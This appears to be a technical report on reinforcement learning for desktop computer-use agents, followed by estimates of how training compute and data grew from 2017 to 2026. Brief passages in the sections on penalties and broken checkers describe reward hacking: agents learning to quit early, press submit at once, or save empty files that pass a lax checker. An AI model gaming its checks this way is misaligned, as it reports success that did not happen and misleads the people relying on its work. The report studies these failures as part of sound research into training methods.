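1. The software picks 32 tasks. Each has an instruction, such as changing all the text in a presentation to a given font, a script that sets up the desktop, and a checker.
2. It starts eight copies of the desktop for each task, or 256 in total. Each copy runs in its own container, which does the job of a virtual machine, and all eight begin in the same state.
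3. In each copy, the model receives a screenshot and responds with a mouse or keyboard action, up to 50 times. It chooses partly at random, so the eight attempts differ.
4. The checker, a short Python program, inspects the result. For the presentation, it opens the saved file and returns 1 if all the text has the right font and 0 otherwise. An attempt that runs out of steps gets −0.2.
5. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group of eight and adjusts the weights accordingly, with a limit on how far one update can push the policy.

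The updated model then attempts the next 32 tasks. Throughout, 16 GPUs run the model on the desktops and 48 calculate the weight updates.

The next table shows how far each attempt's reward is from the group average, ignoring the −0.2 penalty. This difference determines how strongly the attempt changes the weights.

| Successes out of 8 | Average reward | Each success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
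| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

Every difference in the first and last rows is zero, so the eight attempts contribute nothing to the update, even though they took more than an hour of desktop time in total.

If the agent completes a task 1% of the time, only 8% of its groups contain both a success and a failure. At 10% the figure is 57%, and at 50% it is 99%. Lv and colleagues therefore keep a running estimate p of the agent's success rate on each task, and choose tasks with a probability proportional to

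exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.25²))

A task's sampling weight is 1 if the agent completes it half the time, 0.61 at 25% or 75%, and 0.14 at 0% or 100%. About a fifth of each batch is a random selection from the remaining tasks, so the agent still revisits very easy and very hard ones. Without this sampling method, the final OSWorld score was 63.7 instead of 68.7.

Software also adjusted the tasks. When the agent failed one, the software found where the agent first went wrong and turned the intermediate goals into easier tasks. When the agent succeeded, the software combined similar tasks into a harder one. Adding these tasks raised the score from 64.6 to 68.7. The easier tasks serve the same purpose as the half-completed flight forms of 2019, but nobody has to supply the correct actions.

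The −0.2 penalty may teach the agent to give up sooner. If all eight attempts fail, but four stop early and four run out of steps, the rewards differ, so the group still changes the weights, in favor of stopping early. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which would make this update as strong as one from four successes and four failures. Gur and colleagues' early agents similarly learned to press the submit button immediately.

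### Long failures and critical steps

Ding and colleagues at Tencent found a different problem with comparing whole attempts. Failed attempts tend to be longer, because the agent keeps trying things, and each of their steps affects the update. Suppose one attempt succeeds in 20 steps and scores 1, while another fails after 60 steps and scores 0. The ordinary average score is 0.5, so the success contributes 20 × 0.5 = 10 and the failure contributes 60 × −0.5 = −30, which gives the failure more influence on the update. Ding and colleagues weight the average by the number of steps, which lowers it to 0.25 and makes the contributions 15 and −15.

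The team also used a teacher model to compare failed attempts with successful ones and mark where each failure began, so that the update could concentrate on those steps. With this method and a sampler that favoured weak areas, training often needed fewer than half as many updates to reach a similar score, but the final score didn't consistently improve. They concluded that the coverage and quality of the data were the main limits on further gains. If so, a better RL algorithm would make training more efficient without making the agent much better.

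### Slow desktops

An average ScaleCUA attempt takes nine minutes, including the model's computation. A full run of 1,000 updates makes 256,000 attempts in eight days, which adds up to about 4.4 years of desktop time. Even the small setup in *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), a project to make training environments more efficient, needed 128 environments for every update because it ran 16 tasks eight times each.

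In a run of Tencent's desktop app, the median step took 3.0 seconds, including 2.1 seconds for the model to respond. Most of the rest was spent carrying out the action, waiting for the screen to settle and taking the next screenshot. If the model responded instantly, 50 steps would still take about 45 seconds.

Screenshots also slow training. If the model keeps every screenshot of a 50-step attempt in its context, each step takes longer to compute. If the software treats every step as a separate training example, it must process the history 50 times. ScaleCUA keeps only the most recent screenshots, along with a text record of earlier steps, and trains on the attempt in a few longer pieces. In a test, this took 265 seconds per update, compared with 750 seconds for training on each step separately.

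Keeping more screenshots might not have helped the agent. On one task, it had to save open blog articles as PDFs named after their titles. It succeeded in seven of eight attempts when it kept five screenshots. With only one screenshot it forgot about the names, and with eight or more it got stuck repeating actions.

ScaleCUA needed far less practice than CC-Net. Its 256,000 attempts contain at most 12.8 million steps, compared with CC-Net's 2 billion frames. One reason is probably that ScaleCUA started from a model that already had some ability. A similar Qwen model with 8 billion parameters completed about 13% of the generated tasks before any of this training.

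### Broken checkers

Lv and colleagues say that each accepted task costs about $1 and takes under four minutes to generate, and that 100 programs working in parallel could produce about 35,000 candidates a day. But fewer than 3,000 of more than 24,000 tasks were good enough for RL.

About 94.5% of ScaleCUA's checkers ran properly, but a checker can run without errors and still give the wrong answer. When experts reviewed 100 attempts at OSWorld-style tasks, they agreed with the checkers on only 78. The checkers rejected 13 of the 82 attempts that the experts considered successful and gave full reward to 9 of the 18 that the experts considered failures, although 18 is a small sample.

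Tencent's team required each checker to score the untouched desktop 0 and a completed example 1. After this test, a language model review still flagged about 18% of the checkers as wrong. The most common fault was being too strict, such as accepting only one of several valid file layouts. Others tested something meaningless or checked the wrong place. For each checker, the team then used software to construct a plausible wrong answer that should be rejected and an unusual right answer that should be accepted, and repaired the checkers that failed.

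The harm depends on whether the errors are random. If a checker accepts a random share f of failures and misses a random share m of successes, the average difference in reward between a success and a failure shrinks from 1 to

D = 1 − f − m

The update still points in the right direction on average, but an equally precise update takes roughly 1/D² times as many attempts. With the error rates from the experts' review, f is 0.50 and m is 0.16, so D is 0.34 and the agent would need about nine times as many attempts.

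Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because the agent can learn to exploit them. If a checker accepts any file with the right name, RL will reinforce saving an empty one, and more training will strengthen that behavior. Ding and colleagues found their smaller model especially prone to learning such shortcuts.

### A model as the judge

If a model could judge the result, there would be no need to write a separate checker for every task. Sumyk and Kosovan gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the instruction and the final screenshot, and asked it whether the agent had completed the task. This works in any program that appears on a screen, but a screenshot often doesn't show whether the agent saved a file or put it in the right folder.

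To correct for mistakes, they set aside a third of their own tasks, labelled the outcomes by hand, and measured f and m for the judge. During training, they replaced each verdict (1 for success, 0 for failure) with

corrected reward = (verdict − f) / (1 − f − m)

Suppose the judge accepts 20% of failures and rejects 30% of successes. A positive verdict then gives a reward of 1.6 and a negative one gives −0.4. The average reward is 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 for a successful attempt and 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0 for a failed one, so rewards are correct on average even though individual rewards are not.

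| Training of UI-TARS | OSWorld (Linux) | Windows Agent Arena | macOSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 33.1% | 8.4% |
| RL with the judge's verdicts | 41.8% | 35.7% | 14.9% |
| RL with corrected rewards | 43.2% | 44.2% | 20.3% |

These results come from separate models, one trained on each operating system. On OSWorld, nearly all of the gain came from the uncorrected verdicts. The correction added 1.4 points, or about five tasks, which could easily be luck. It added 8.5 points on Windows and 5.4 on macOS.

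It isn't clear why the correction helps. It gives every positive verdict one fixed value and every negative verdict another, so it can't identify which verdicts are wrong. Sumyk and Kosovan, who used PPO, note that shifting and rescaling rewards makes no difference to policy-gradient methods on average, though it can affect training stability in practice. In GRPO, subtracting the group's average would cancel the shift and dividing by the group's spread would cancel the rescaling, so the correction would have no effect on the group-based training that the larger open agents use.

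The correction also assumes the error rates stay the same. As the agent improves, it reaches different screens, and it may learn which ones the judge scores wrongly. The team would then have to label new attempts to measure the rates again.

### Whether more data still helps

More demonstrations of the same kind bring small gains once the starting model is good. In *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions*, fine-tuning on 18,000 trajectories instead of 2,000 raised the AgentNetBench score only from 64.9% to 67.1%. AgentNetBench compares the agent's actions with recorded ones and doesn't run the software, so its scores aren't comparable with OSWorld's.

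The same researchers gained as much by changing the training task. They first trained the model on the changes between successive screenshots, using 320,000 pairs from the 18,000 trajectories. The model then reached 67.2% when fine-tuned on 2,000 full trajectories and 69.5% when fine-tuned on all 18,000. The new training task required more compute but no additional recordings.

CUA-Master's fine-tuning data grew over three rounds, from 63,000 tasks to 101,000 and then 115,000. Before each new round, the team looked for the kinds of task the agent still failed and collected more of them. Scores kept rising, but the later data was chosen to fix particular weaknesses, so the rise doesn't show that another 50,000 tasks like the first 63,000 would have helped.

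Choosing data to fill gaps in skills seems to matter a great deal. Tencent's team sorted its tasks by the skills they required and collected more data where coverage was thin. Performance on tasks that span several applications was 15.5 points higher than without this sorting, though the team cautions that it didn't test the sorting in isolation.

Increasing model size may also raise scores. UI-Mate's 27-billion-parameter version scored 10.8 points higher on OSWorld-Verified than its 9-billion-parameter version, but the two also started from different generations of Qwen. Both scored 91.7% on basic operating-system tasks, so the larger model's advantage came from longer tasks in applications.

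### Gains that don't carry over

ScaleCUA gained about 27 points on OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. When Ding and colleagues tested it on Windows Agent Arena, it scored 38.1%, compared with 37.5% for the model it started from. UI-Mate's smaller version, which started from the same model, scored 61.7%. ScaleCUA had practised only on Ubuntu, while Tencent's software could also run practice desktops on Windows and macOS.

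An audit of 1,049 of ScaleCUA's training tasks found none with the same instruction as an OSWorld test task and only two that came close, so copying from the test doesn't explain its OSWorld score. But the agent practised in the same programs that OSWorld uses, so it could learn where their menus are and how their dialog boxes work. That knowledge is useful for any work in those programs, but it evidently hardly helped the agent on Windows.

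## How much compute and data grew between 2017 and 2026

The "100,000x" figure that Chu suggested to Sequoia Capital depends on which 2017 training run is used as the baseline. The largest run that year used about three million times as much compute as training a single World of Bits agent. The FLOP figures for World of Bits in this report are the author's own estimates.

### The compute behind World of Bits

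The agent's convolutional network took a 210-by-160-pixel image as input. Its five convolutional layers needed about 48 million multiply-add operations per forward pass. The reinforcement learning stage ran 12 browsers in parallel for up to 1 million steps, which could be the total or the number for each browser.

| Quantity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | 48 million × 2 | 9.6 × 10⁷ |
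| One training step | × 3 | 2.9 × 10⁸ |
| One agent, a million steps in total | × 1 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| One agent, a million steps per browser | × 12 | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Three runs on each of 100 tasks | × 300 | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

The estimate leaves out the forward pass needed to choose each action, which would add as much as a third. It also leaves out behavioural cloning on the 720,000 pairs of observations and actions. That adds about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for each pass through the data, so even a hundred passes would take less compute than the RL for the whole suite. The estimate also excludes the network's other layers, the browsers' own processing, and the failed experiments, which no paper lists. Even if OpenAI ran everything ten times before it got the published results, the total would be only about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

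This was very little compute even in 2017. A good graphics card of the time peaked at about 10¹³ FLOP per second. At a tenth of that speed, it would finish the arithmetic for one agent's million steps in about five minutes. The 12 browsers, each running at 12 steps per second, needed about two hours to produce those steps. The card would have been idle for most of the run, so a faster one would have saved almost no time.

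OpenAI also had far more compute available. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's first Dota 2 agent, which played one-on-one matches in August 2017, took 6.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. That is between 170,000 and 2 million times the estimate for one World of Bits agent, and between 600 and 7,000 times the estimate for the whole suite. So OpenAI could have given one web agent 100,000 times the compute that year, if it had found a way to use it. Using it all for practice would have required 100 billion steps, or about ten days in 10,000 browsers at once.

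### The largest recent training runs

The modern figure in the ratio is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, took 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5.0 × 10²⁶. A later Epoch AI summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

Anthropic gave a rare official figure on 4 December 2026, when co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included some that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses.

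At least one careful outsider, Vladimir Nesov, had done so. Nesov, who publishes compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov revised this to about half as many chips, doing 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic. Those chips do 16-bit operations at half the speed of 8-bit ones, so the new guess is roughly a quarter of the old one in FLOP. Nesov also pointed out that "most" allows for exceptions, and that Claude Fable may well be one.

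OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to pretrain GPT-6 Astra, but the run used more than 100,000 GPUs. If 100,000 H800 chips ran for 90 days, they would perform 1.2 to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on Epoch AI's assumptions that an H800 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and that pretraining achieves 15–35% of that peak. Newer chips two or three times as fast would raise the range to 2–8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The upper part of that range is more likely, since OpenAI's Aidan Clark called the run the company's largest "by far" and GPT-4.5 had already taken about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

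### Which starting point gives 100,000

The next table shows how many times larger two recent compute values are than several starting points. The lower value, 10²⁶ FLOP, is Anthropic's upper limit for most of its 2026 models, and the higher is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

| Starting point | FLOP | Growth to 10²⁶ | Growth to 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One World of Bits agent, a million steps in total | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 350 billion | 1.7 trillion |
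| One World of Bits agent, a million steps per browser | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 29 billion | 140 billion |
| The whole MiniWoB suite | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion | 500 million to 5 billion |
| OpenAI's Dota 2 agent of August 2017 | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 170,000 | 830,000 |
| Largest run of 2017, a Google image model | 8.4 × 10²⁰ | 120,000 | 600,000 |
| Largest run of 2016, Google's translation system | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 15,000 | 76,000 |

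Chu's number fits the growth of the largest training runs very well. But it understates the growth from World of Bits to the models behind recent agents by a factor of at least a thousand, and possibly by more than ten million.

A factor of 100,000 also fits OpenAI's own biggest projects. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and 2.1 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, two of the company's general models from the 14 months before ChatGPT agent. Those are 63,000 and 350,000 times the Dota agent's 6.0 × 10²⁰. An OpenAI researcher who thinks of scale as the size of the company's biggest runs would naturally guess that figure of 100,000.

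Growth rates lead to a similar estimate. Epoch AI writes that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown 4.4x a year since 2010, but the regression below that text gives 4.7x, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. Over the eight years from 2017 to 2025, compute would grow about 140,000-fold at 4.4x a year and about 240,000-fold at 4.7x.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable ones at any time, has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Eight years of growth at 5x would multiply compute by about 390,000. That total is quite uncertain, because growth at 4x would give about 66,000 and growth at 6x about 1.7 million.

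Extending the trend to 2026 is riskier. Growth of 5x a year for nine years would multiply compute by almost 2 million. At that rate, the record would have risen from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ to about 3 × 10²⁷ by September 2026, and no known run is close to that size. Some company may have trained a model at that scale in secret, but McCandlish's statement suggests that at least one leading developer was getting better models without following the trend.

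### Bigger budgets and cheaper chips

Most of the growth came from spending more money. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5x a year while compute grows 5x, so each dollar buys about 1.43x as much compute as a year earlier. This is close to its separate estimate that chips' performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year since 2023.

Larger budgets account for 78% of the growth on a logarithmic scale (log 3.5 / log 5). If the split has been the same since 2017, a 100,000-fold increase in compute would come from spending about 7,800 times as much and getting 13 times as much compute per dollar, so OpenAI would have had only a 13-fold increase without spending more.

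Developers spent some of the money on longer training runs instead of more chips. Epoch AI found that training time has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, and attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to it. The annual figures suggest a smaller share. If compute grew 5x a year, longer runs account for about 21% of that growth (log 1.4 / log 5). Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make no economic sense, because developers who start later can use better chips and methods, and it expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027.

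The final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent almost $10 billion, a rate of about $40 billion a year. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, and with the chip speed and utilisation given above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost between $160 million and $370 million, less than 1% of a year's spending at the 2026 rate. The rest has to cover serving customers, experiments and other models.

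The final training run can shrink while the total compute used to develop a model grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but probably used more to develop it when experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5, and Clark's description of GPT-6 Astra supports this prediction.

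### What better algorithms add

FLOP measure how much arithmetic a developer did, not how well it used that arithmetic. McCandlish said that many recent gains came from better algorithms, not just more compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the other companies' algorithmic improvements.

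This is hard to quantify, but falling prices give a rough idea. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that it falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Cheaper chips account for a factor of about 1.5, which leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 for everything else.

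But this is the price of running a model, and part of the fall comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one that someone still has to train. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the real improvement may be smaller.

Nesov guesses that the pretraining methods that became available in 2026 are about as effective as tripling compute. Purely as an illustration, if algorithms had improved threefold every year since 2017, the gain over eight years would be about 6,600-fold. Combined with 100,000 times the compute, that would have the same effect as using 660 million times the compute with the old methods.

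Such a multiplier has a clear meaning only when both methods can reach the same result. It works for comparing two ways of pretraining a language model. But nobody knows how much compute the World of Bits method would need to complete an OSWorld task, or whether any amount would be enough, so the multiplier can't be calculated in that case.

### How much of the compute goes into RL

Developers have disclosed very little about RL's share of training compute. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart of performance against RL compute but removed the numbers from the compute axis. Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP includes RL, as backslashN noted, but Anthropic gave no breakdown. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their pretraining loss over time, which measures how well a model predicts text before any RL. As Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities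 for pacing the frontier* (2026), that loss doesn't depend on the RL stage, so it can't show how large the stage was.

The clearest disclosure comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor increased RL 20-fold for its Composer 1.5 model and used more compute on RL than on pretraining the base model. The article concludes that the same is true of frontier labs, but one company's coding model is weak evidence for that. RL can overtake pretraining much more easily when the base model took little compute to pretrain.

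Everything else is an outside estimate.

| Model | RL's share of training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 and o3 | Small | Epoch AI's judgement |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | About 15% | Difference between two Epoch AI estimates |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Up to about 30% | Difference between two Epoch AI estimates |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | About half | Guess by an outside observer |
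| Composer 1.5 | More than half | Disclosed by Cursor |
| ScaleCUA, 2026 | Under 1%, for computer use only | Author's estimate from published GPU hours |

DeepSeek made R1 by training its V3 model further. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1, including V3's training. The DeepSeek figure is the difference between these estimates, which is 15% of R1's total and includes any other training after V3.

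The same subtraction for Grok 3 and Grok 4 gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 30%. This estimate is less reliable because some of the difference may be additional pretraining. If the difference was all RL, Grok 4's RL used about 230,000 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program and the largest RL run of 2017 in Epoch AI's table. Chu's multiplier would then fit the largest RL runs about as well as it fits the largest runs of any kind.

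The guess for late 2025 comes from *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, which assumes that Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and that pretraining took at least 10 times as much compute as the original GPT-4, or over 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov now thinks that Opus 4.5 probably used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total. RL and pretraining could still have used equal amounts, but each would then have used less than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

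By a rough calculation from published figures, the RL for ScaleCUA, the open agent from Tsinghua and Z.AI, used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining its starting model. The RL took up to 12,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 5–20% of their peak speed during RL, because the model spends much of the time generating its own attempts. Using the H800's peak speed, 12,000 hours come to between 2 and 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pretraining a 9-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. That token count is inferred from Epoch AI's estimate for the older Qwen2.5-32B. The calculation excludes the RL that Alibaba had probably already done on the starting model.

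RL takes a larger share of chip time than of FLOP. If utilisation is 12.5% in RL and 25% in pretraining, the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, each FLOP of RL takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining. RL's 30% share of Grok 4's FLOP would then be 46% of the chip time, and the two stages would cost nearly the same.

### Demonstrations, text and practice

Data grew much less evenly than compute.

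| Quantity | World of Bits | Later systems | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours that people recorded for training | 17 | 6,300 (CC-Net); 40,000 (FDM-1) | 370; 2,400 |
| Hours of video with inferred actions | None | 70,000 (VPT); 11 million (FDM-1) | No ratio |
| Pretraining tokens | None | 15 trillion (Llama 3) | No ratio |
| Distinct tasks for RL | 100 | Nearly 3,000 (ScaleCUA); about 12,000 (CUA-Master) | 30; 120 |
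| Practice steps for one agent | 1 million or 12 million | Up to 12.8 million (ScaleCUA) | 1 to 13 |
| Environments in parallel | 12 | 600 (ScaleCUA); over 2,000 (CUA-Master) | 50; 170 |

Apart from one loose comparison, none of the ratios reaches 100,000. FDM-1's video is about 650,000 times as long as the World of Bits recordings, but the video was not recorded as demonstrations, and FDM-1 trained on only part of it.

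World of Bits used no pretraining text, so this comparison starts from the original transformer of 2017. The transformer processed about 7.5 billion tokens, counting repeats, while Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, 2,000 times as many. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1-405B, the largest model in that family, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 5 million times the transformer's compute. Even in language modelling, then, text grew far less than compute. The remaining factor of roughly 2,600 comes from the size of the network.

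The change in the amount of practice, measured in steps, is the most surprising. ScaleCUA took at most 13 times as many steps as one World of Bits agent, and perhaps about the same number. The 300 runs in the estimate for the whole MiniWoB suite took at least 300 million steps in total, over 20 times as many as ScaleCUA. Yet ScaleCUA's RL used between 2,000 and 100,000 times as much compute as those 300 runs combined.

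All of that increase came from the computation at each step. ScaleCUA used between 1.7 and 6.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per step, because its 9-billion-parameter network processed a screenshot and a history of earlier steps. One step took about as much arithmetic as a million-step training run in 2017.

OpenAI may have increased practice far more than the open projects did. World of Bits used 12 browsers. Chu's "thousands" of virtual machines would be a few hundred times as many, and Sun's "hundreds of thousands" would be at least 17,000 times as many. With 200,000 machines, OpenAI could make all of ScaleCUA's 256,000 attempts in two rounds. OpenAI, where World of Bits began, hasn't published how many attempts its agents made, so how much their practice grew is unknown.

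## What each increase in reinforcement learning compute buys

Most measurements of how much additional RL compute improves performance come from language models solving mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check each answer and no desktop environment is needed.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance grows with RL compute. Most of their runs trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems, and after every 100 updates the model made 16 attempts at each of these. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

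R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the share of correct answers after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the score the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and had a ceiling of 0.645, a midpoint of 10,909 hours and a steepness of 1.70. At 50,000 hours, (10,909 / 50,000)^1.70 is 0.075, so the model had made 1 / 1.075, or 93%, of its total gain. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

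| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 40,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% |

A 13-fold increase, from 3,000 to 40,000 hours, produced 80% of the gain. A further tenfold increase from 100,000 hours would add at most 1.5 percentage points to the score. The last row is an extrapolation, but when Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of the run, it closely matched the next 50,000.

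So if a company had already run this training to the end, another 100,000-fold increase in compute would be almost entirely wasted. The formula assumes that the model and the problems stay the same, and Khatri and colleagues used their extra compute to train on the same problems again.

### Raising the ceiling

Some changes to the method raised the ceiling. In an early version, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. In the final version, longer answers (up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, and so did more attempts per update. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a ceiling of 0.710 and outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute.

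Other changes mostly made training faster. For example, the software can reduce idle time by sending new weights to the GPUs generating attempts as soon as the weights are ready, without waiting for a whole batch to finish. How the method averages and rescales the rewards also affected speed more than the ceiling.

The division is not clear-cut. Removing any one improvement from the final method, even the more precise arithmetic, barely changed the ceiling. Three identical runs also had ceilings that differed by up to about 0.02, so differences that small could be due to chance.

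Short experiments can favour the method that does worse in a long run. After 10,000 GPU-hours, the version with fewer attempts per update had made 93% of its total gain, while the version with more attempts had made 46% of a gain that would end up larger. A researcher who stopped early would probably have chosen the version with fewer attempts.

### More pretraining makes RL compute worth more

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to measure how pretraining changes the returns to RL. They pretrained small language models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them with RL on puzzles, giving a reward of 1 if the model got every move right and 0 otherwise.

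Models with more pretraining scored higher at the same RL compute and gained more points from each tenfold increase in it. For a model with 20 million parameters and little total compute, the best split put only 5% into RL. That share rose to 32% when total compute was larger. The researchers also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text, and it too improved faster under RL when it had more pretraining.

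The benefit of multiplying RL compute therefore depends on the model's pretraining. Chu's multiplier of 100,000 could mean a large improvement for a model with good pretraining and almost none for a model without it. The chess experiments can't show what RL would do starting from random weights, because every model had some pretraining.

### Ord's comparison with longer reasoning

A company can also improve a model's answers by letting the model reason for longer each time someone uses it. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord argued that RL needs far more additional compute than longer reasoning does to produce the same gain. His main evidence was OpenAI's published charts of scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

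| What increased | Increase | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning compute, o1 | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| RL compute, o1 | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| RL compute, o1 and o3 together | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

Ord concluded that RL compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to raise the score from 20% to 80%, compared with 100-fold for reasoning. The exact figures in the table give a smaller increase for RL, between 4,300-fold and 7,400-fold (10^(60/16.5) and 10^(60/15.5)). Ord's later version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, includes a copy of the o1 chart with numbers on the compute axes, which confirm the 100-fold range.

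Ord also compared successive models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third as many tokens. On two other tests, GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3. Ord said this would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but he inferred that increase from the pattern, so the GPT-5 result isn't separate evidence for it.

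Ord argued that scaling RL had still brought gains for little extra compute because RL started so small. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, or 5.5-fold. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point and that another tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In the later version, he allowed for another 100-fold increase.

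His boldest estimate was that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. He combined two rules of thumb: a 100-fold increase in pretraining is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in reasoning, and RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as reasoning does. An error in either rule would be greatly magnified at this scale, so the estimate is much less reliable than the comparison based on AIME.

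### The replies to Ord

Ord believes most of RL's benefit comes from making longer reasoning useful, so users pay for that reasoning again with every answer. In an early comparison of two Claude models, the one trained for reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens, and the extra tokens improved performance much more than RL did at a fixed length. In the LessWrong discussion *How well does RL scale*, Ord said that Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had objected that RL makes models much better with the same number of tokens.

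Ord's data partly support Hendrycks. If a tenfold increase in RL compute helps as much as a threefold increase in reasoning, it adds about 15 points on the straight part of the curve, whether the model reasons briefly or at length. Ord accepts this gain but considers the gain from longer reasoning larger.

Another commenter objected that RL raises the level at which longer reasoning stops helping. If a model levels off at 40%, no amount of extra thinking can take it to 80%. Epoch AI likewise replied in February 2026 that RL lets models do some tasks that they could not do before, however long they reasoned. This could explain why extra steps on OSWorld-Verified helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than they helped Operator's model, though nobody has shown that RL caused the difference.

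Epoch AI also thought Ord had too little data to support a general rule. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO did, so a slope based on o1 and o3 may be a poor guide to later models. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of its costs.

Longer answers may explain much of the poor slope. DeepSeek's R1 wrote about 500 tokens per answer early in RL and about 9,000 later. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many updates. Ord worked this out during the discussion and agreed that it might explain a good part of what he had observed. If so, a company could improve the slope by controlling answer length.

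The cost of reaching a given score also falls over time. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but Epoch AI estimates that the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. The high cost of longer reasoning may therefore be temporary.

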